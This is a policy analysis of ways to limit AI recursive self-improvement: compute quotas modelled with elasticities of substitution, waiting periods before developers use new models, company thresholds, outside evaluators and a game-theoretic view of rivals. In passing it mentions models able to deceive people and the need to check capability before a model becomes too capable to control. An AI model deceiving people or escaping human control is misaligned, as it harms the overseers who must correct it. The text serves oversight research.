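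The main objection to narrow systems is that they lack much of what people build general models for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models are useful because they develop a broad range of knowledge and abilities. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and looking for new uses for existing drugs. A developer of narrow systems would need a separate one for each kind of work, and would have to know in advance which kinds justified building one. Many jobs also mix several kinds of work, as when an analyst reads a contract, writes a short program and explains the result to a client.

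Restricting a model to a narrow field protects against recursive self-improvement only when that field is far from software. An assistant that did nothing but programming would be narrow by ordinary standards, yet it would have most of the skills that now speed up AI research. Programming is also among the most valuable uses of AI, so a developer would have to give up one of its best products to get the protection.

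## Limits on computing power for experiments

A company can limit the computing power its models use for experiments without restricting their programming skills. This limit, called a compute quota, can apply to a whole company, a project or a single agent, as RSIGym's $500 budget does. Quotas are easier to define than limits on research ability, because a company can count chip-hours and stop a job when an agent has used up its quota.

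The quota still has to specify which uses count. Research takes computing power for final training runs, the experiments that precede them, and the agents that do the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A quota on experiments alone would let a company run as many agents as it could afford, so the quota's effect would depend on how well extra agents can make up for missing experiments.

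### Can labour replace computing power?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers (such companies now employ thousands). These AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn more from small tests. But finding out whether an idea works in a large model may eventually require training one.

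Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the computing power for experiments, $L$ the labour of people and AI systems, and $Y$ the research output. If the two inputs have equal shares,

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

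When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes. When it equals 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{KL}$, which is Cotra's simple model.

Suppose a quota fixes $K$ at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 1,000. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L} = \frac{2}{1 + 0.001} \approx 1.998.$$

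A thousandfold increase in labour doesn't quite double output, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. With $\sigma = 2$,

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{K} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}\right)^2 \approx (0.5 + 15.81)^2 \approx 266.$$

Now suppose the company halves the quota.

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 units of labour | Output after halving computing power | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
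| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 29% |
| 2 | 266 | 261 | 2% |

If the company had halved the quota before the rise in labour, output would have fallen by 33 percent with the low elasticity and 27 percent with the high one. A company that tests a quota while labour is still scarce may therefore learn little about how well the quota will work later.

### What companies' spending suggests

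Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company should use more computing power per employee. The more easily one can replace the other, the larger this shift and the higher the elasticity. If the relative price of researchers doubles and computing power per employee also doubles, the elasticity is 1.

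Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Using raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a quota weak. They then assumed that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which they calculated by dividing its research computing power by the amount it used for training. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

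The two estimates disagree because chips became cheaper while models became larger. Companies bought so much more computing power that wages became a smaller share of their spending, which looks like replacing researchers with cheaper computing power. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on researchers, as one would expect if researchers were a poor substitute for experiments.

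Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, which fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but calculating chip prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

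The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI researchers might be better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a test at one-thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed predictive advantage doesn't change the elasticity, but an advantage that grew as AI improved would make a compute quota less and less restrictive.

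The evidence is mixed on whether limiting computing power for experiments would block recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though such small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger sizes. Lin and colleagues' predictor replaced most of the experiments that their training would otherwise have needed. But the Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

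Researchers often see computing power as a limit. In Field and colleagues' interviews, published in 2026, 16 of the 25 participants named possible constraints on automating AI research. Eleven mentioned computing power, the most common answer, and 5 mentioned data. Some participants thought more chips would solve the problem, while others saw physical limits that could prevent explosive growth. The interviews are good evidence that chips were scarce in 2025, but weaker evidence that far more capable automated researchers would need as many experiments.

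Ten participants also described a trade-off between using chips for research and for serving customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. A company with a limited total supply would therefore have a strong incentive to move chips from serving customers to running its research agents. Preventing this requires a separate quota for research.

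### Acceleration with a fixed supply

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, which is close to what would happen under a strict company-wide quota.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark index behind Anthropic's AECI scores. They estimate that a 1 percent improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They also assume that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually brings about 1 percent more efficiency, since both had been growing roughly threefold a year. If each extra point raises research effort by a fraction $u$, the loop sustains its own acceleration when

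$$6.5u > 1,$$

or when $u$ is above about 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is spread over those 16 points, each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. That is probably too high, as is the fourfold figure, and labour is only one input to research. However, 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may contribute more per point.

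An experiment quota would lower $u$ if experiments and labour are complements, because each improvement in AI would then add less to research. The size of the effect is unknown, but a company's budget gives some indication for small cuts. If the company spends its money efficiently and experiments account for 60 percent of research spending, cutting experiments by 1 percent should lower research effort by about 0.6 percent. The companies have not published what share of their research spending goes to experiments.

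Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would measure the elasticity much more directly. Using AI agents as the labour would make the trial cheaper. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Whitfill and Cunningham discussed the work in a July 2026 research note for METR. They considered shortages of data, experiments and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

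A stricter quota would also cover the chips that run research agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research with those chips and the human staff held fixed. Better AI can then help by doing a larger share of research tasks or by doing more work per chip. If only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work, while the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research if only efficiency grows.

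Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli measures each by a return that must exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of an actual explosion. A quota on agents' chips therefore might not prevent acceleration. The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so a quota that also covered experiments would be tighter than the one it tests.

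### Gain and delay

A quota could make AI progress slower while each improvement still led to a larger one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the pace of progress from this amplification. Whether improvements amplify depends on the ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

The gain, $a$, measures how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The closure, $\chi$, is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, $h$, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows over successive development cycles if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, although AI may still be improving quickly for other reasons in the second case.

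The delay, $\tau$, is the time before an improvement returns as more productive research. It doesn't determine whether improvements amplify, but it limits how fast they can do so. However much computing power a company has, the growth rate of a small extra gain cannot exceed

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}.$$

With a ratio of 1.5, the extra gain takes at least ten months to double if the delay is six months, and at least twenty months if it is a year.

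In the simplest version of the model, computing power affects only the basic pace of research, not the gain or the delay, so a quota slows progress without stopping amplification. But Burtsev acknowledges that computing power can also affect the gain, the closure and the length of a development cycle. The delay grows if ideas have to wait for chips, and the closure falls if many good ideas are never tested.

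Suppose $a/h$ is 1.5. If 80 percent of the gain survives, the effective ratio is 1.2 and improvements amplify. If a tight quota reduces the surviving share to 60 percent, the effective ratio falls to 0.9 and improvements fade. The quota then stops the amplification but not progress. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say how tight the quota would have to be.

Quotas on separate companies may also need to be tighter to account for what the companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an internal ratio of 0.8, so neither amplifies its own improvements. If learning from each other adds 0.3 to both ratios, the combined ratio is 1.1, which is high enough for amplification. Improvements could spread through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

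### How efficiency loosens a quota

A quota limits chips or money, but better software lets the same chips do more. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip) in the Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures suggest that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved no more than that.

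AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Google Cloud reports that this recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. For a company under a fixed quota, the same improvement would be like receiving 0.7 percent more chips. That is a lot of hardware at Google's size, but it would not noticeably weaken the quota.

AI has since become a more regular part of this work. In a May update, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, when such work had previously taken people months. Gains can be larger at companies with less-tuned code. According to daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training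 speed of one kind of model.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system for writing kernels produced code that ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and cut development time from weeks to hours. But these gains apply to individual operations, and some disappear when the operations run together. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that four agents wrote kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in use. When the researchers combined the successful kernels, 26 of the 71 large components that had beaten the existing code on their own gave wrong results. Another went from 30 times as fast to 7 times. Claude's 52-fold speedup of a small training program is likewise weak evidence of how far a company could stretch its quota.

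Better training methods matter more than faster kernels. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. At those rates, if a quota cut a company's computing power to a tenth, the company could make up the loss in one to two years. The quota would have to shrink to between a third and a tenth of its size every year to stay equally restrictive. A quota set in dollars would loosen even faster, because chips also become cheaper.

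Progress would probably be slower under a quota, however, because the estimates come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips for experiments. Efficiency also helps less if research depends on testing ideas near the size of the largest models. A method that makes training twice as efficient improves both the experiment and the final model, so, as Whitfill and Wu observe, it does not increase the number of large experiments a company can run for each final model.

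Some methods pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = T \times \min(A, T),$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $T$ the computing power for training and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. If a quota fixes $T$ at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Any further improvement in algorithms has no effect until the company gets more computing power. Real progress is unlikely to be so rigid, but the more it resembles this case, the lower the ceiling that a quota on training runs would impose.

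Burtsev also considers how computing power could limit a company that may know how to build a system but lack the chips to run it. In one scenario, a superhuman system needs 100 times the computing power of a human-level one, and the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. A company that starts with twice the computing power needed for the human-level system would wait almost 16 years before it could run the superhuman one. These numbers are illustrative, and methods that need less computing power would shorten the wait.

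### Block, cap or slow

A quota affects the six routes very differently. It barely limits harness edits, which need few experiments. Fine-tuning can also bring gains on a small budget, and doubling the budget in RSIGym added little. Agents with poor judgment may run out of useful ideas before they use up their budget. A quota limits the invention of training methods more, because a company eventually has to test them on large models.

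A quota on computing power that covers only AI agents would still let a model suggest experiments for engineers to run on the company's chips. A company-wide quota would also limit the engineers' experiments, though the model could still help people choose which ones to run. Neither quota would apply to people who stole the model's weights, since they would use their own hardware.

A quota can block a particular route to self-improvement by giving it less computing power than it needs, but to block self-improvement as a whole, the quota would have to nearly stop the company's research. A practical quota slows the routes that depend on experiments. If labour is a good substitute for computing power, it slows them only slightly once AI researchers are abundant.

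If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the quota also caps the speed of research. AI keeps getting better, but each improvement does little to speed up the next, so the recursive part of the process ends. The evidence doesn't establish whether labour is a poor substitute, and the cap would rise whenever researchers found ways to learn more from each chip.

The large experiments that show whether a method works at full size are the most promising target. They use many chips at once, so a company or regulator can find them more easily than thousands of small tests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. That would let a government restrict the large experiments without taking chips away from customers or safety research.

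## Limits on how developers use AI in their own research

Under a limit on computing power, researchers can still ask a model which experiments would make the best use of what they have. Limits on tools, weights and training pipelines leave the same gap, since engineers can use even a text-only model's advice to build its successor. Closing that gap requires restricting what the developer's staff may use a model for, and when.

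People already use a great deal of AI work to build new models. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in September. Anthropic counted Claude as leading when it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. People led the rest, presumably with plenty of help from Claude.

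### What the proposals would forbid

The broadest call for limits came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already urged the same.

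How much a limit on recursive self-improvement would forbid depends on how the term is defined. Fortune notes that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement. Under that definition, the limit would cover an engineer who asks Claude to debug a training job. If the term means only a fully autonomous loop, no company would have to change anything yet.

The end point is vague too. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. One was to ensure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes.

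Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a much more specific suggestion in June 2026, in posts that Willison quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but companies could still advance it by taking turns. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and a rival's scores 95. The rival might use the leader's model to build one that scores 105. The rival would then have to stop using its new model for frontier work, but the old leader could use it to reach 110.

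The rule might still slow progress a little, because the leading team could never work with the leading model. But that team could use its second-best model or keep its best one out of the rankings. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone. The suggestion was aimed at Anthropic, which was then keeping its strongest model for its own research while limiting what outsiders could do with it.

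Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow recursive self-improvement without halting AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The idea has support inside the industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies.

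In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Developers would have to wait between training a new frontier model and using it to improve future ones. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

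Unlike a limit on tools or weights, a wait before developers use a new model in their research also stops engineers from asking it for research advice. Older models can still give it. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that even a 14-day wait gives people more time to study the new model before using it and prevents the tightest self-improvement loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one.

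How much the wait slows the loop depends on how long a generation takes. If developing a model takes $T$ days and no work on the next one happens during a wait of $d$ days, the pace falls to

$$\frac{T}{T+d}$$

of what it was.

| Time to develop a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

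The real slowdown would be smaller because people and older models would keep working. A 14-day wait therefore has little effect at the pace of late 2026, but it would have more if AI cut the time between model generations to a month.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary wait hopelessly short. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed law's 60-day wait would add almost a year. In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the proposed law might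 be just enough, but Anthropic's own wait is much too short.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Reece. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. They would cap the capability of the models the loop produces, whereas Amodei's plan slows the loop itself. A company could still automate its research completely as long as the resulting models stayed below the limit, so someone would have to measure a model's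 ability before it became too capable to control.

The most detailed scheme comes from China, in a commentary by the *Economic Observer* (2026), *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"). It is not official policy. The commentary criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for regulating models by their abilities and catastrophic risks without breaking up the loop itself. It sorts AI research into five levels:

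1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra restriction.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and leave logs.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure get limited resources and must pass outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the research process need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not proceed unsupervised, and every experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

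The levels come with four "gates", which restrict a system's permission to modify itself and do original research, control its access to key resources, prevent it from judging changes it made, and require human approval for every major change. The gates mostly combine the restrictions on pipelines and computing power described earlier. The first level leaves the advice route open, because a company could keep people nominally in charge and describe all of the system's work as assistance.

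The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has not yet proposed a prohibition. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to turn the answers into risk thresholds and procedures for responding when they are crossed. Its starting point is that nobody agrees which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

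| Proposal | What it would forbid | Effect on advice that people carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Recursive self-improvement, until research makes it safe | Depends on the definition |
| Howard | Frontier work by the leading company with its top model | Moves it to rivals |
| Anthropic's own wait | Capability research with a new frontier model for 14 days | Delays the newest model's advice |
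| Amodei's proposed law | The same for 60 to 90 days | Delays it longer |
| Altman and Brockman | Models too far beyond people's abilities | Allows it up to the cap |
| *Economic Observer* | Unsupervised full recursion, with conditions on levels 2 to 4 | Allows it as ordinary assistance |

### What company thresholds require

AI companies also set their own rules in safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would make their models more dangerous and what the company plans to do when a model reaches them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways of meeting Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two.

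The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting the doubling before observing it. This matters because benchmarks reveal a faster trend only after the company has done the research that produced it.

Events in the summer of 2026 show how hard the threshold is to apply. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers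 at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. If the July models had crossed it, the company took nearly four months to reach that conclusion. At twice the old pace, those months produced roughly as much progress as eight months had before.

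*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* from February, METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

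Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to closer monitoring. Zinner says the company plans to respond by recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models, doing ambitious security research, testing systematically whether its models are aligned, and publishing its progress and findings. None of these measures limits how much research Claude may do. Anthropic has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

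Closer monitoring is useful because a company can't restrict research it has lost track of. But a threshold that leads only to monitoring doesn't slow recursive self-improvement. The 14-day wait slows it a little, and Anthropic announced that wait separately as an experiment.

### Where ordinary coding help ends

Any limit on developers must distinguish forbidden research from permitted programming. The obvious way to do this is by the purpose of the work, as Anthropic does when it rules out "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

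A developer's purpose in using AI is often hard to establish. In Anthropic's investor video, which Willison transcribed, the company describes asking Mythos to get Claude running on AMD's chips. Adding support for a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Mythos did it in three days and wrote almost all the low-level code. This was ordinary software engineering that helped Anthropic serve customers, but it also gave the company more usable computing power for training the next model. A rule against such work would cover much of the company's programming, but exempting it would leave one of the most productive parts of the self-improvement loop unrestricted.

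The *Economic Observer* bases its levels on how much the AI does without people. This is easier to observe than purpose, and it would put companies under stricter rules as their systems took over more of the research. Claude leads 26 percent of the work at Anthropic, which would seem to put the company at level 3. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, which would probably move Anthropic to level 4. However, a company could stay at a lower level by having engineers approve each step, even if they approved nearly everything.

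Rules about who can use a new model and when are harder to dispute than rules about purpose. Anthropic knows when it finished training a model and who has access to it, so it could bar everyone except safety testers from using it for 60 days. But the company could not use its best model to fix security holes or support other safety work during that time. If it allowed those uses, it would again have to judge the purpose of each one. A wait that starts after training may also fail to cover help that a model gives during training, as when early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped OpenAI train later ones.

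### How an outsider could check

Outsiders have to rely heavily on a company to learn whether it is keeping to a limit. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from AI companies, and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

METR's work at Anthropic went further than most outside checks, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had only its internal report to work from. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees.

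Embedded evaluators would be a considerable improvement. They would have ongoing access and could examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei.

Even with that access, checking how people use a model is much harder than counting chips. If 1,000 researchers each make 50 requests a day, they will make 700,000 requests during a 14-day wait. To confirm from access logs that nobody used the new model for capability research, evaluators would need to know what each request was for. They could have another model sort the requests, then inspect a sample themselves. They would also need to rule out unlogged access, which is why the *Economic Observer* calls for experiment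 records that nobody can alter.

Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware-based verification technology so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance with an agreement. Such technology might reveal a large training run, but it would be of little use for detecting an engineer asking a model for a better training recipe, because answering takes very little computing power. An international agreement would therefore probably have to limit training runs rather than such advice.

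### What happens if a rival does not comply

A company that holds back may only give a competitor the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that pacing has to apply across the industry. A month later, Anthropic did delay a model on its own. Constantin quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

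Conitzer's two-player game helps to show when it makes sense to hold back from starting recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage $r$ to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each is left with $1-2r$.

With $r = 3/4$, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one player starts, that player gets $1/4$ and the other gets $-3/4$. Starting is better whatever the other player does, but each gets $-1/2$ if both start and 0 if neither does. With $r = 1/4$, both gain from starting. With $r = 3/2$, starting hurts even the player who does it, so both should hold back even without an agreement.

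If one player starting already creates all the danger, each player gets $1-r$ when both start. In that case, when $r$ is above 1, each player does best by doing what the other does.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. Suppose a second start adds a fraction $a$ of the damage done by the first. A player then gains by starting if $r < 1$ when its rival has held back, and if $ar < 1$ when its rival has started. The middle column shows the case $a = 1/2$.

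| Damage from one start, $r$ | Second start adds as much | Second start adds half as much | Second start adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 3/2 | Both hold back | Each copies the other | Each copies the other |
| 5/2 | Both hold back | Each copies the other only if $ar<1$, so both hold back | Each copies the other |

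These cases call for different rules. Where both players start and lose, each gains by breaking a promise, so a government or treaty has to enforce the limit. Where each copies the other, neither wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so they mainly need a reliable way to check that it is being kept. This makes embedded evaluators and verification technology more valuable.

Fear of falling behind makes cooperation harder. If a player also loses 1 when the other starts alone, then in the middle column, copying a rival who has started is worthwhile until $r$ reaches 4 instead of 2. This fear is similar to Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building advanced AI first.

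Conitzer uses two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable to illustrate the case in which developers copy each other. If either lights a candle and the house is flammable, it burns down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light one might as well do the same. This would be a strange habit to start, but the neighbours could have formed it when their candles were tiny and harmless, then kept it as the candles got bigger. AI companies have similarly long been used to everyone pushing ahead. Conitzer thinks the arrival of recursive self-improvement changes the situation enough that they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

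The game assumes that both players agree on the risk, which may be its least realistic feature. A company that puts $r$ at $1/4$ will start whatever its rivals do, even if those rivals put $r$ at 3. The game also treats starting as a single act, whereas companies automate their research gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could make the decision sharper by defining a red line, but they would again have to say where ordinary coding help ends, which is difficult.

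Amodei's plan therefore depends on government. Some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems, as Amodei acknowledges, and a law would also bind companies that think the risk is small. The *Economic Observer* argued in July that companies fear losing to competitors more than they fear the risks, and that no major company had slowed its own models because of those risks. Anthropic's delay has since been a modest exception.

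### The case against limits

Some researchers think the danger is overstated. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a story published by Fortune, that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. He said that attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Thickstun is right that the process is not new, and agents' weak record at inventing methods supports his point about leaps. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before suggests that AI help can add up to large gains even without such leaps.

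Conitzer quotes Anthropic's argument that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. This is a good reason to doubt that even fast recursive self-improvement would transform society overnight, but a very capable model could still do damage through software without waiting for laboratories or elections.

Others accept that AI is speeding up research but object to who would control it. Howard is mainly concerned about the imbalance of power when one company uses its best model for frontier research and keeps others from using it that way. A limit that applied only to outsiders would worsen this imbalance. The objection is weaker against a waiting period that binds every leading company, although that rule would still leave the most powerful systems under the control of a few companies.

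Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and an authoritarian state might build it first. In the earlier essay, Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. Today's models can do both, so researchers could use the extra time from a slowdown to study them. Brakel and Häggström would reply that these abilities are also a reason to stop sooner.

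The strongest practical objection to a broad ban is that safety researchers also want AI's help. If models keep getting more capable, alignment work may fall behind without automated researchers. Anthropic's wait allows this help because it covers only research meant to improve capabilities. Conitzer supports using some AI help in alignment research but sees a contradiction in automating it completely. The last alignment work people did would be to build the system that takes over the research, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what might go wrong afterwards. Conitzer's impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automated alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement.

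An exemption for safety research would also allow some work that contributes to recursive self-improvement. When Claude agents found a better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one, success was measured by how well the strong model performed. A company could classify such a project as safety research and use the result to train a more capable successor. Outside evaluators would have to judge which projects qualify, because the company benefits from a broad definition.
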